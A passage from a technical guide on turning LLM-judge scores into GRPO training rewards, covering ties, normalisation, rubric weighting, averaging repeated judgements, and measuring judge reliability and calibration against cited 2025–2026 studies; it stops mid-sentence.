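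If the judge puts nearly all the probability on one score after reasoning, as Gemini usually did, the token probabilities add little to an average over several runs. Not having them then matters much less than the cost of the extra judgements.

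## Turning scores into rewards

A score of 8 out of 10 can reach the trainer as 0.8, as a pass, or as one term in a weighted sum. GRPO only compares rewards within a group, so some of these choices make no difference, while others determine whether the policy can learn anything from the group.

### Ties and uniform groups

GRPO favours one response over another only if their rewards differ. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures of how often rewards are equal. The tie rate is the share of response pairs in a group that have the same reward, averaged over all groups. The uniform-group rate is the share of groups in which all responses have the same reward.

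Their example is a group of eight responses, with six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0. Eight responses form 28 pairs, and 15 of those are ties between the six equal rewards, so the tie rate is 53.6%. The group still produces an update because the rewards aren't all equal. The advantages are 0.44 for each of the six, −0.27 for the seventh response and −2.40 for the last. The policy mainly learns to avoid the last response, and learns nothing about which of the six is best.

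*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that the policy may still change in a uniform group, where every advantage is zero, because GRPO typically includes a separate penalty for moving away from a reference model. It also uses a simple baseline for pass/fail rewards. If each response passes with probability p, the expected rate for groups of k responses is:

uniform-group rate = pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ

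In groups of eight, the chance that a group is uniform, with all responses passing or all failing, is 0.8% when half the responses pass, 16.8% when 80% pass and 66.3% when 95% pass. A pass/fail reward therefore provides less signal as the policy improves. Differences in difficulty between prompts make this worse. If the policy passes 99% of the time on half the prompts and 1% of the time on the other half, the average pass rate is 50%, but 92% of groups are uniform.

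### Constant judge scores

A judge that gives every response in a group the same high score is no more useful than one that gives them all zero. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Correct Is Not Enough* by showing that adding the same amount to every reward in a group raises the mean by that amount and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so the advantages stay the same. They then extend the result to their own reward, which multiplies the judge's score by another quantity.

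In their method, TraceLift, the policy writes only the reasoning for a problem, and a second model with fixed weights uses it to write the answer:

reward = 0.5 × test result + 0.5 × judge's score × uplift

The test result is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The uplift is q − q₀, where q is the second model's success rate with the reasoning and q₀ is its success rate without it. If the judge's score is always c, the expected reward is 0.5(1 + c)q − 0.5cq₀. Since q₀ is the same for the whole group, the ranking then depends only on q and not on the judge's score.

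This nearly happened in one of their experiments. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted with a rubric, gave the maximum score to 573 of 600 samples. Its average score was 0.99, which could easily have been mistaken for a sign of excellent responses. The resulting policy averaged 51.5% on four coding benchmarks, compared with 54.9% when a reward model trained for the task supplied the scores. Training on test results alone reached 52.3%, so the prompted judge did not help.

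Likewise, if every response in a group meets a rubric criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to every reward and so has no effect on the advantages, whatever its weight.

### Rescaling, clipping and thresholds

Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the advantages either, as with the lenient judge in the introduction. So if the judge's score is the whole reward, the GRPO update is the same whether a developer divides an 8 by 10 to get 0.8 or maps the scale from 1 to 10 onto 0 to 1 and gets 0.78.

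The choice matters again if the trainer doesn't divide by the standard deviation, if a filter uses a fixed cut-off, or if the code adds another reward to the judge's score. Suppose a correct program earns 1 point and the judge rates its style from 1 to 10. Without rescaling, a two-point difference in style outweighs correctness.

When Han and colleagues added the reward model's score to the test result instead of multiplying the score by the uplift, the average on the coding benchmarks fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. The sum rewards reasoning that reads well even if it doesn't help the second model.

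Clipping can create ties. Many rubrics subtract points for faults such as dangerous advice, so a reward can be negative. Here are four responses before and after the code raises negative rewards to 0:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Advantage | −1.21 | −0.17 | 0.17 | 1.21 |
| Clipped reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Advantage after clipping | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 1.50 |

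Clipping gives the harmful first response the same penalty as the third, which is merely useless. Clipping is safer as a guard against invalid values, as in the work of Bhattarai and colleagues, where weights are never negative and rewards should already lie between 0 and 1.

A threshold discards even more information. With a pass mark of 0.7, the earlier group of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 becomes 1, 0, 0 and 1, with advantages of 0.87, −0.87, −0.87 and 0.87. The second and third responses now get the same penalty. A threshold does remove noise in scores far from the pass mark, but it also makes 0.69 a failure and 0.71 a success. The effect of a lenient pass mark on the policy is covered later.

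### Choosing a scale

| Verdict | Possible rewards | Smallest step on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 1 to 10 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 0 to 100 | 101 | 0.01 |
| Five yes/no criteria with equal weights | 6 | 0.20 |
| Five yes/no criteria with weights 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 | 10 | 0.11 |

The tie rate depends on how often the judge gives each possible score. Suppose a judge using a scale from 1 to 10 gives an 8 in 50% of cases, a 7 in 30%, a 6 in 10% and a 9 in 10%. Two independent scores then tie 36% of the time, compared with 10% if the judge used all ten scores equally often.

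Judges also tend to cluster their scores on longer scales, as Nadaf's judge did by using only ten or so scores between 0 and 100. If a judge writes only multiples of 10, responses worth 76 and 84 both get 80, which hides an 8-point difference, while responses worth 74 and 76 get 70 and 80, which turns a 2-point difference into 10. A judge that uses the whole scale may instead score inconsistently, giving 78 one time and 83 another to a response that it would always give a 4 out of 5.

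Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, tested finer scales with expected scores, which the previous section introduced as a cure for ties. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored pairs of attempts at tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which an agent works through a computer's command line. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the successful attempt scored higher than the failed one:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
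|---|---|---|
| Score tokens in the calculation, from 1 to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Judgements averaged, from 1 to 16 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Criteria, from 1 to 3 | 75.2% to 76.4% | 78.3% |

They attribute the first gain to better separation between correct and incorrect attempts. Their measure of separation, the average score gap divided by its standard deviation, rose only from 0.775 to 0.799. If the gaps are normally distributed, that increase adds about 0.7 percentage points of accuracy, so most of the 4.4-point gain probably has another cause.

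Written scores tied in 26.7% of comparisons after one judgement and in 5.5% after averaging sixteen. Expected scores never tied, and one judgement with them was about as accurate as sixteen with written scores. For one pair, Kwok and colleagues ran each method 100 times:

| Method | Correct attempt higher | Tie | Incorrect attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written score, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
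| Expected score, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

Breaking the ties helped overall, but it also produced 31 wrong preferences where the written scores were tied. In training, a wrong preference pushes the policy towards the worse response, whereas a tie favours neither.

These results don't show that a 20-point scale would help when a parser reads written scores. In the comparison by Wang, Zhang and Choi described earlier, a 99-point scale didn't make written scores more accurate. When token probabilities aren't available, a scale from 1 to 10 is reasonable, and more criteria or repeated judgements are better ways to get finer rewards than a longer scale.

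### Weighting and summing rubric criteria

With yes/no criteria, the usual reward is a weighted share of the points available. Zhang and colleagues write it as:

reward = Σ wₖzₖ / Σ max(wₖ, 0)

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and zₖ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. Only positive weights count in the denominator, so a perfect response gets 1. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, and a "yes" means the fault is present. The judge prompt has to state this, because a judge may otherwise answer "yes" to mean the response is good.

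Splitting a score into criteria also averages out some of the judge's noise. Bhattarai and colleagues show that if the errors on the criteria are independent and equally large, their variance falls by a factor of:

effective number of criteria = (Σ wₖ)² / Σ wₖ²

Five equal weights count as five criteria, but weights of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 count as only 2.5. Errors that affect several criteria at once don't average out in this way. If the judge overlooks a paragraph, for example, it may fail the response on every criterion that the paragraph addresses.

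Neither formula helps if the rubric leaves out something important. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to analyse every company on the NASDAQ. A rubric from a single prompt gave high weights to listing all the companies and describing each one's strategy. A better rubric rewarded the response for saying that the request was impractical and suggesting a narrower scope.

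Fu and colleagues prompted a model to write such criteria in five roles, including user, domain expert and educator, and to give each a weight from 1 for polish to 3 for a core need. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained with these rubrics scored 1.7 points higher on BiGGen Bench and 3.4 points higher on HealthBench-Hard than with the best rubrics written in one role. The code removes only exact duplicates, so a requirement for evidence counts three times if it is worded differently in three roles. Fu and colleagues accept this because agreement between roles may show that a criterion matters. A developer who sets weights by hand should add up the weights of overlapping criteria to check whether the balance is right.

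### Separate criteria or one overall score

When a reward is the sum of separate verdicts, those verdicts show why a response got it. A single overall score needs fewer calls to the judge and suits qualities that are hard to split into a list. Bhattarai and colleagues advise against using separate criteria when the target is holistic.

*Rubrics as Rewards* by Gunjal and colleagues is an early example of the first approach. According to Zhang and colleagues, it trained policies with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using rewards derived from a judge's rubric verdicts. Later work gives only indirect evidence on whether summing verdicts is better than using one overall score. Bhattarai and colleagues trained one policy on summed criteria but did not run a comparison with an overall score. Fu and colleagues compared different rubrics but summed the verdicts for all of them.

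In the Terminal-Bench test, averaging three criteria was 1.9 points more accurate than using the best single criterion. But each criterion covered only part of what makes an attempt correct, such as the format of its output, so none gave a true overall score. Three criteria also take three times as many judgements as one, and repeating a judgement raises accuracy too, so some of the gain may come from the extra judgements.

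Zhang and colleagues found some evidence in favour of overall scores. They gave a judge the full rubric, asked for one score from 0 to 100, and kept the highest-scoring of several responses. The chosen response beat a single response in all 32 settings, by an average of 7.8 points with 4 candidates and 17.2 points with 40. An overall score can therefore contain plenty of information if the judge sees the rubric, although the experiment used the scores only to select responses, not to train a policy.

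### Do better judgements give better training?

Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly. They started from a common setup, in which the judge assesses one criterion per call and writes a critique followed by true or false. They then changed one part at a time:

- a rating from 0 to 10 instead of true or false
- the verdict before the critique, or no critique at all
- all criteria in one call instead of one call each

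The policies were Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, trained using GRPO with groups of eight responses. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. Each policy was trained on medical or scientific questions and then tested on two benchmarks in the same field, with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. These combinations gave 16 comparisons for each change.

To measure the quality of the judgements, they compared each judge's verdicts on fixed responses with the combined verdicts of three stronger models. They also repeated each judgement five times and checked whether the critique supported the verdict.

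**Ratings.** Policies trained on ratings scored higher in 10 of the 16 comparisons. The tie rate fell in all eight combinations of policy, judge and field, and the uniform-group rate fell in seven. But the judge that became more accurate wasn't the one that trained better policies:

| Judge | Effect of ratings on accuracy | Comparisons in which ratings gave the better policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Lower in all 4 settings | 7 of 8 |
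| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Higher in 3 of 4 settings | 3 of 8 |

The accuracy figures for the two formats aren't fully comparable, because a rating one point off still counts as 90% correct, while a wrong true/false verdict counts as 0%. This scoring also favours ratings in the repeated judgements, where they were more stable in seven of eight settings. The overall result could be due to chance, since a fair coin lands heads at least 10 times in 16 tosses 23% of the time.

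Having the judge give its verdict before its critique produced the best policy in 12 of 16 cases, including ties. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the judge, this order was best or joint best in all eight cases, even though the judge's tie rate was higher than with the critique first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's inaccurate critique may mislead its own verdict. This fits Laddha and colleagues' earlier finding that Qwen2.5-3B became less accurate on mathematics when it reasoned first. The critique can't have improved a verdict written before it, so the advantage over verdicts without a critique must come from the different prompt or from chance.

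The tie rate can rise sharply with little effect on test scores. With Qwen3-1.7B as the policy and GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, leaving out the critique raised the share of uniform groups in medicine from 6.2% to 38.8% over the first 80 steps of one run. Average test scores barely differed, at 0.262 against 0.261 on HealthBench and 0.323 against 0.321 on the other medical test.

Assessing all criteria in one call (batching) gave the better policy in 6 of 16 comparisons and lowered accuracy in 7 of 8 settings. The smaller judge became more lenient, especially towards criteria in the first part of the list. In science, its uniform-group rate rose from 4.7% to 25.3% with one policy and from 2.6% to 33.8% with the other. GPT-OSS-20B was much less affected, so batching may be an acceptable saving with a strong judge.

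In these experiments, batching changed the quality of judgements and of training in the same direction, but ratings did not. Many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. In a follow-up with a 7-billion-parameter policy, ratings did better in three of four tests, as did giving the verdict before the critique, while the results for batching were even. Two candidate judges are therefore worth comparing in short training runs, graded by an independent model, as well as on accuracy.

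### How normalisation enlarges small differences

Because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the differences, even trivial ones can produce full-sized advantages. The first group below is the one from the introduction. The second has the same pattern with differences a hundred times smaller:

| Rewards | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.191 | 0.78, −0.26, −1.31, 0.78 |
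| 0.708, 0.706, 0.704, 0.708 | 0.00191 | 0.78, −0.26, −1.31, 0.78 |

With the formula used here, the squared advantages in a group of n responses add up to n − 1 unless all rewards are equal. So if the responses are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the update is as large as one based on real differences.

*J4R* (2025), a method for training judges with GRPO, gives an example in which one group has rewards of 1.5 and 1.0 and a second has rewards of 1.0 and 0. The reward gap is twice as large in the second group, but the gap between advantages is 2.31 in both. *J4R* adds a second advantage, computed over both groups together, which changes the gap to 3.07 in the first group and 3.83 in the second.

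The effect is strongest when all but one of the responses get the same reward. If that one's reward is lower by any amount, its advantage is −(n − 1)/√n, which is −2.47 in a group of eight and −5.48 in a group of 32. A response that gets 0.79 when the seven others get 0.80 is penalised as heavily as if it had got 0.

Weights can lose their effect in the same way. If responses differ only on a minor criterion with a weight of 1 and all meet the others, the advantages are the same as if that criterion had a weight of 3. The policy then learns to meet the minor criterion as quickly as it would learn to meet an essential one.

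This also applies to a judge's score that the developer meant as a small bonus. Kwok and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a reward for the correct answer and format, plus a coefficient β times a judge's score for the reasoning. Early in training, all answers in a group are often wrong, so the judge's score provides the only signal. Adding the judge's score cut the number of training steps needed to reach a given accuracy by about 10%, averaged over three runs.

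The judge score's coefficient, β, cancels out in groups where all the other rewards, including the format rewards, are equal. Judge scores of 0.52, 0.50, 0.48 and 0.50 then give advantages of 1.22, 0, −1.22 and 0, whether β is 1 or 0.01. A small β therefore limits the judge's influence only in groups where the other rewards differ.

There are three simple ways to limit the enlargement. The trainer can skip the division, as Hugging Face's trainer allows. It can leave out groups whose spread is no larger than the judge's usual noise. Or it can add a constant to the standard deviation before dividing. Most implementations already do this to avoid dividing by zero, but the constant is tiny (0.00000001 in the work of Bhattarai and colleagues). With a constant of 0.05, the largest advantage in the first group above shrinks from 0.78 to 0.62, while the one in the second shrinks to 0.03. The right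 constant depends on how noisy the judge is, and these works don't test larger ones in training.

### Averaging repeated judgements

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses how often noise gives an advantage the wrong sign, so that training discourages a response it should encourage. It assumes that the errors in the scores are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of σ. In a group of n responses, the difference between a response's score and the group mean then has an error with a standard deviation of σ√(1 − 1/n). Averaging K judgements per response divides this standard deviation by √K.

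Suppose a response in a group of eight is truly 0.05 better than the group's mean, and a single judgement has a σ of 0.1:

| Judgements averaged | Chance of the wrong sign |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 8 | 6.5% |
| 16 | 1.6% |

In practice, the gains from averaging will be smaller, because repeated judgements share the same biases. Kwok and colleagues also found that the first few repetitions helped most. If the scores are normalised and the responses are equally good, averaging doesn't help at all, because dividing by the standard deviation scales the remaining noise back up.

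Averaging can also fail to correct a single bad judgement. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports three cases in which a judge gave an answer 0 in one repetition and full marks in the other two. Suppose this happens to one response in a group of eight perfect responses. If the first judgement is the bad one, the response has a reward of 0 and an advantage of −2.47. After three judgements, its average rises to 0.67, but the other seven responses have 1, so its advantage is still −2.47. The median of its three scores is 1, so using the median gives all eight responses the same reward and removes the false penalty.

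The median, or a majority vote for yes/no criteria, is safer when errors are rare but large. The mean is better when errors are small and frequent, because it preserves differences that the median would turn into ties.

*Rubricon* (2026) judges each criterion three times and computes a separate total for each run. When it compares two responses, it counts only differences above a set margin. A training pipeline could use the same three totals to estimate the judge's noise and decide which groups have scores too close together to trust.

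The main drawback is that making three judgements per response triples the number of calls. Repeating the judging only for groups whose scores have a very small spread or one outlier takes fewer calls. The code should then rerun the judge on the whole group, because repeating only the low scores would correct those that were too low by chance but leave in place those that were too high.

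## Measuring how reliable and calibrated the scores are

Averaging several judgements pays off only if the judge's errors are mostly random. Five tests show what kind of errors a judge makes, and the first two need no human labels:

| Test | Usual statistics | What it can show | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same judgement | Share of identical scores, reliability coefficient | Random noise | Errors the judge makes every time |
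| Change something irrelevant in the prompt | Flip rate, average change in score | Sensitivity to order, labels and wording | Errors common to all versions of the prompt |
| Compare with human labels | Accuracy, kappa, rank correlation, error rates | Whether scores follow quality | Depends on the statistic, as described below |
| Check calibration | Calibration error, prediction intervals | Whether a score means what it says | Whether the judge can tell responses apart |
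| Repeat on fresh data | The same statistics again | Whether earlier results came from tuning | What happens once the policy changes |

### Repeating the same judgement

For the first test, the developer runs the judge several times on the same responses, with the same prompt and settings. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) has two small judges score each response three times from 0 to 100. It uses both the share of responses with three identical scores and the standard deviation of the scores, because the share alone can't distinguish scores of 84, 85 and 84 from scores of 20, 85 and 50. Neither set is identical, but the first varies much less.

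Temperature has a large effect on how consistently judges repeat their scores. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, a temperature of 0.7 caused 38% to 100% of the variation between repetitions, depending on the judge.

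Greedy decoding doesn't always remove the remaining variation between runs. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0 through Google's cloud platform. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict between runs only 0.13% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 5% to 10% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict 4.9% of the time overall, but all of those changes came from roughly one comparison in eight, where the rate was about 40%. Ayyagari suspects the cause is rounding differences that depend on which other requests the server is processing, but did not test this.

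Most of this noise cancels out in a leaderboard, where each model's result averages hundreds of verdicts. All ten Gemini runs put the same models in the top places. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, repeated GPT-4o mini's judgements ten times on 200 items per task and got 95% intervals only 0.009 to 0.021 wide for the average scores, though that was still about as wide as the gap between neighbouring models. In training, the noise has less chance to cancel, because each response's reward often comes from a single judgement.

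Results also depend on the task. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran three judges three times on several benchmarks. On MT-Bench, the most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same judgement in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Its Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.563, and Llama 3.1's was 0.265. The usual target is 0.8.

### Why a reliability coefficient depends on the responses

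A reliability coefficient is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between responses:

reliability = variance between responses / (variance between responses + noise variance)

Suppose a judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. On a mixed test set where the responses' stable scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, its reliability is 2.25/2.5, or 0.9. In a GRPO group of similar responses whose stable scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the same judge's reliability is 0.5. A developer should therefore measure reliability within groups of responses to the same prompt, because the trainer uses the score differences within those groups.

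*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) gives an example using KR-20, a related coefficient that measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank responses. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-item checklists with known correct verdicts. On the 180 answers with readable verdicts, KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so even a perfect judge would have had a mediocre KR-20.

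In simulations with the error rate fixed at 4.7%, changing how much the answers differed in quality moved the reliability coefficient KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu advises developers to report every coefficient alongside the value it takes when computed on the correct labels.

### Changing what should not matter

A judge that repeats its scores under one prompt may give different ones when someone reorders the rubric. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* with five judges at temperature 0. The original prompt described the scores in order from 1 to 5 and contained no reference answer. The researchers reversed or shuffled the descriptions, replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals, or added a reference answer labelled with a score of 5.

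The table shows the percentage of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 responses:

| Judge | Reversed rubric | Shuffled rubric | Letters | Roman numerals | Reference scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 22.6 | 18.2 | 16.5 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2 | 30.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 28.9 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2 | 34.9 | 30.5 | 33.0 | 36.5 |
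| Mistral-Small-24B | 31.0 | 28.0 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 35.4 |

Changes to the order or labels moved scores by an average of 0.19 to 0.53 points on the 5-point scale, and adding the reference moved them by 0.41 to 0.77. Li and colleagues assumed that temperature 0 made the judges deterministic, so some of these score changes may be ordinary variation between runs. A developer who repeats the test should also run the original prompt twice and use the flip rate between those two runs as the baseline.

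A rubric change can have a high flip rate without making the scores worse. Reversing the rubric raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores from 0.567 to 0.584, and shuffling it raised the correlation to 0.595, but shuffling lowered the correlation for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues recommend unconventional formats such as a reversed rubric or letter grades, but the gains are too small and uneven to justify adopting one without first testing it on the judge being used.

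The evidence for giving the judge a full-mark reference answer is stronger. With a reference scored 5 and a majority vote over three runs, GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.567 to 0.605 on BiGGen Bench and from 0.553 to 0.634 on a second dataset, FLASK. The vote may account for part of the gain. References scored 1 to 4 were risky because several judges tended to give scores close to the reference's score.

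Replacing the judge is a larger change. In Ayyagari's tests, average MT-Bench scores differed between judges by about 2 points out of 10. On Arena-Hard, Gemini and the Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 judges ranked 18% to 29% of model pairs in opposite orders, though answers cut off by a token limit affected these figures.

### Comparing scores with human labels

Each common statistic can make a poor judge look good in its own way. Accuracy is misleading when most responses deserve the same verdict. If 90% of responses are good, a judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

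κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the judge that accepts everything, chance agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0. But ordinary kappa treats all disagreements equally, whether a judge gives a 4 or a 1 to an answer that deserves a 5. Weighted kappa suits numerical scores better because it penalizes larger differences more.

Mean absolute error measures how large the mistakes are, but it can favour a judge that gives everything an average score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes how an automated search for better judge prompts replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then gave no readable scores, and the software recorded a 3 for everything. The mean absolute error improved from 0.96 to 0.92 because human scores were closer to a constant 3 than to the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s.

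Rank correlation would have exposed this, since it can't be computed for a constant score. It measures whether better responses get higher scores and ignores how high the scores are. A correlation computed across many prompts can still mislead, because a judge may recognise that easy questions usually get better answers even if it can't rank the answers to any one question. GRPO needs only the ranking within each prompt, so the developer should compute the correlation separately for each prompt.

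For pass/fail verdicts, the rates of false passes and false fails are more informative than overall accuracy. Zhu's judge was wrong on 4.7% of its checklist verdicts, but it passed 10.4% of the items that were missing and failed only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting a few items might remove many of the errors.

A comparison between two judges should use the same examples for both, because parse failures are not random. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses only examples where both judges gave a readable verdict. It then applies McNemar's test, which compares how often only the first judge was right with how often only the second was.

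### Judges with and without explicit reasoning

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared small Qwen 3 models with their built-in reasoning mode on and off. The judges picked the better of two responses from RewardBench, and every pair appeared in both orders. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, with accuracy in percent and the average compute relative to judging without reasoning:

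| Method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 1.0 |
| Repeated judgements, combined | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 3.0 |
| Seven worked examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 1.3 |
| Explicit reasoning | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 1.8 |

Reasoning raised average accuracy by 10.5 points using less than twice the compute, while combining repeated judgements added 0.9 points using three times the compute. The exception was safety, where the rubric did better, probably because it spelled out what a correct refusal should contain.

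Reasoning also made the judge less sensitive to irrelevant changes. It raised consistency from 83.4% to 91.3% when the two responses swapped places, and from 73.9% to 83.5% when the worse response became longer. But when the prompt named a supposed author such as ChatGPT, reasoning lowered consistency on hard chat from 85.7% to 83.7%. Even with reasoning, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 46.6% on hard chat, below the 50% expected from guessing.

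These gains are larger than those found earlier by Laddha and colleagues, whose judges had a reference answer, and by Wang, Zhang and Choi, whose older judges wrote only a short explanation. Reasoning seems to help most when the judge has something to work out and has learned to reason at length.

Wahi provides some evidence on newer judges, from a model family released in 2026. The judge scored the quality of 54 code directories from 1 to 5. Moving the explanation before the score, without changing the rubric, raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 23 directories (42.6%) to 28 (51.9%). The original prompt had produced 25 matches before earlier changes reduced the number to 23, so the gain over the original was only three directories.

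### Calibration and prediction intervals

Expected calibration error is the usual statistic for a judge that states the probability that a response is correct. The developer groups judgements by stated probability, compares the average probability in each group with the share of correct responses, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a judge gives 100 responses a probability of 0.9, and 75 of them are correct. It gives another 100 a probability of 0.6, and 55 are correct. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the calibration error is 0.10. However, if half of all responses are correct, a judge that always gives 0.5 has an error of 0, even though its scores can't separate correct responses from incorrect ones.

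A score from 1 to 5 isn't a probability, so it needs another method. Kumar and colleagues used conformal prediction, which puts an interval around each score that should contain the human rating in a chosen share of cases, here 90%. In its simplest form, the method has four steps:

1. Collect responses with human ratings and set some aside for testing.
2. Use the rest to learn how to predict the human rating from the judge's probabilities for the five scores.
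3. Find the margin of error that covers 90% of human ratings on labelled examples.
4. Put this margin around each new prediction, and check on the test responses that about 90% of the human ratings fall inside.

Their preferred version also lets the width vary between responses. They tested it on 5,717 responses about images from 14 tasks, each rated by one person, and on a separate set of image captions called Polaris. The intervals can be up to 4 points wide. For the judge LLaVA-Critic-7B, some of the results were:

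| Task | Correlation with human ratings | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|
| Image aesthetics (AesBench) | 0.40 | 2.08 |
| General knowledge about images (WIT) | 0.16 | 2.38 |
| Charts (ChartQA) | 0.51 | 3.08 |
| Visual mathematics (MathVista) | 0.38 | 3.37 |
| Infographics (InfographicsVQA) | 0.41 | 3.50 |
| Image captions (Polaris) | 0.91 | 0.68 |

ChartQA had the highest correlation of the 14 tasks, but its interval was 3.08 points wide. An interval that wide could run from 1.5 to almost 4.6, which is consistent with nearly any decision. WIT had a much lower correlation but a narrower interval. As with the lenient judge in the introduction, a judge can rank well and still be unsafe to use with a fixed threshold.

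The judge's average scores at each level of human rating, over all 14 tasks, show why:

| Human rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic's average score | 2.73 | 3.21 | 3.79 | 4.10 | 4.26 |

The scores rank the responses correctly, but a filter that keeps everything with a score of at least 3 would keep the average response that a person rated 2. The developer should therefore use labelled examples to choose a threshold that lets few enough bad responses through.

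Part of this compression may come from the human labels. Each response had only one rating, so some of those rated 1 probably deserved a 2 or 3, and even an accurate judge would seem to overrate them. The Polaris labels are averages of several people's ratings, which may partly explain the much narrower intervals on that dataset, although judging captions is also a simpler task.

The 90% coverage is an average over all responses, and it depends on new responses resembling the labelled ones. Coverage can be lower for particular groups, such as responses with a human rating of 1, where it was 88.9%. These are the most important responses for a reward pipeline to recognise.

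### Repeating the tests on fresh data

A developer who keeps changing the judge prompt until it agrees with a set of labels is partly fitting the prompt to that set. Wahi tuned the code-quality judge on 15 directories and reached 80% exact agreement with human scores. The same prompt reached 51.9% on the full set of 54, which includes those 15. If the judge matched the same 12 of the 15 again, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

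Overfitting is the most likely cause, but the source of the labels changed too. Humans scored only the 15 directories. A model labelled the other 39, after being tuned to come within 0.3 points of the human scores on average. The first result was also very uncertain, because 12 matches out of 15 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 96%.

The remedy is to set aside a second labelled set before tuning and use it only after the prompt is final. The data should be split by question, so that responses to the same question don't end up in both sets. Confidence intervals should also treat each question as a unit, since a judge's errors often cluster by question. Zhu computed the interval for the 4.7% error rate this way and got 2.6% to 6.9%. Treating all 1,800 verdicts as independent would give about 3.7% to 5.7%, which is misleadingly precise.

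### What averaging can and cannot fix

If the reliability of a single judgement is ρ, a standard formula from test theory gives the reliability of the mean of K judgements:

reliability of the mean = Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.6 and K = 3, this is 1.8/2.2, or about 0.82. The formula assumes independent errors, and averaging doesn't reduce bias that all the judgements share.

Suppose 60% of the variation in scores comes from quality, 20% from a bias that every run repeats, such as a preference for long responses, and 20% from random noise. Averaging three runs raises the share that comes from quality to 69%, and no number of runs can raise it above 75%. Repeating the judgement would not reveal the bias. Two runs would have a correlation of 0.8 because they share the bias as well as the effect of quality, and the Spearman-Brown formula would then give a reliability of 0.92 for the mean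 of three runs.

*LLM Judges as Raters* found that nine of twelve judges scored essays with a reliability of at least 0.8 from a single judgement, but each of the twelve had its own bias. It concludes that repeating the judgements makes the scores more precise but does not remove the bias.

A majority vote has the same limit, because it approximates the judge's own long-run verdict, which may be wrong. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a majority vote needed an average of 11 judgements to match the verdict of 50 judgements with 95% probability.

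### Correcting a pass rate

When the judge's error rates are known, a correction can remove the bias from an average pass rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the classical formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If TPR is the true-positive rate, the share of good responses that the judge accepts, it can be written as:

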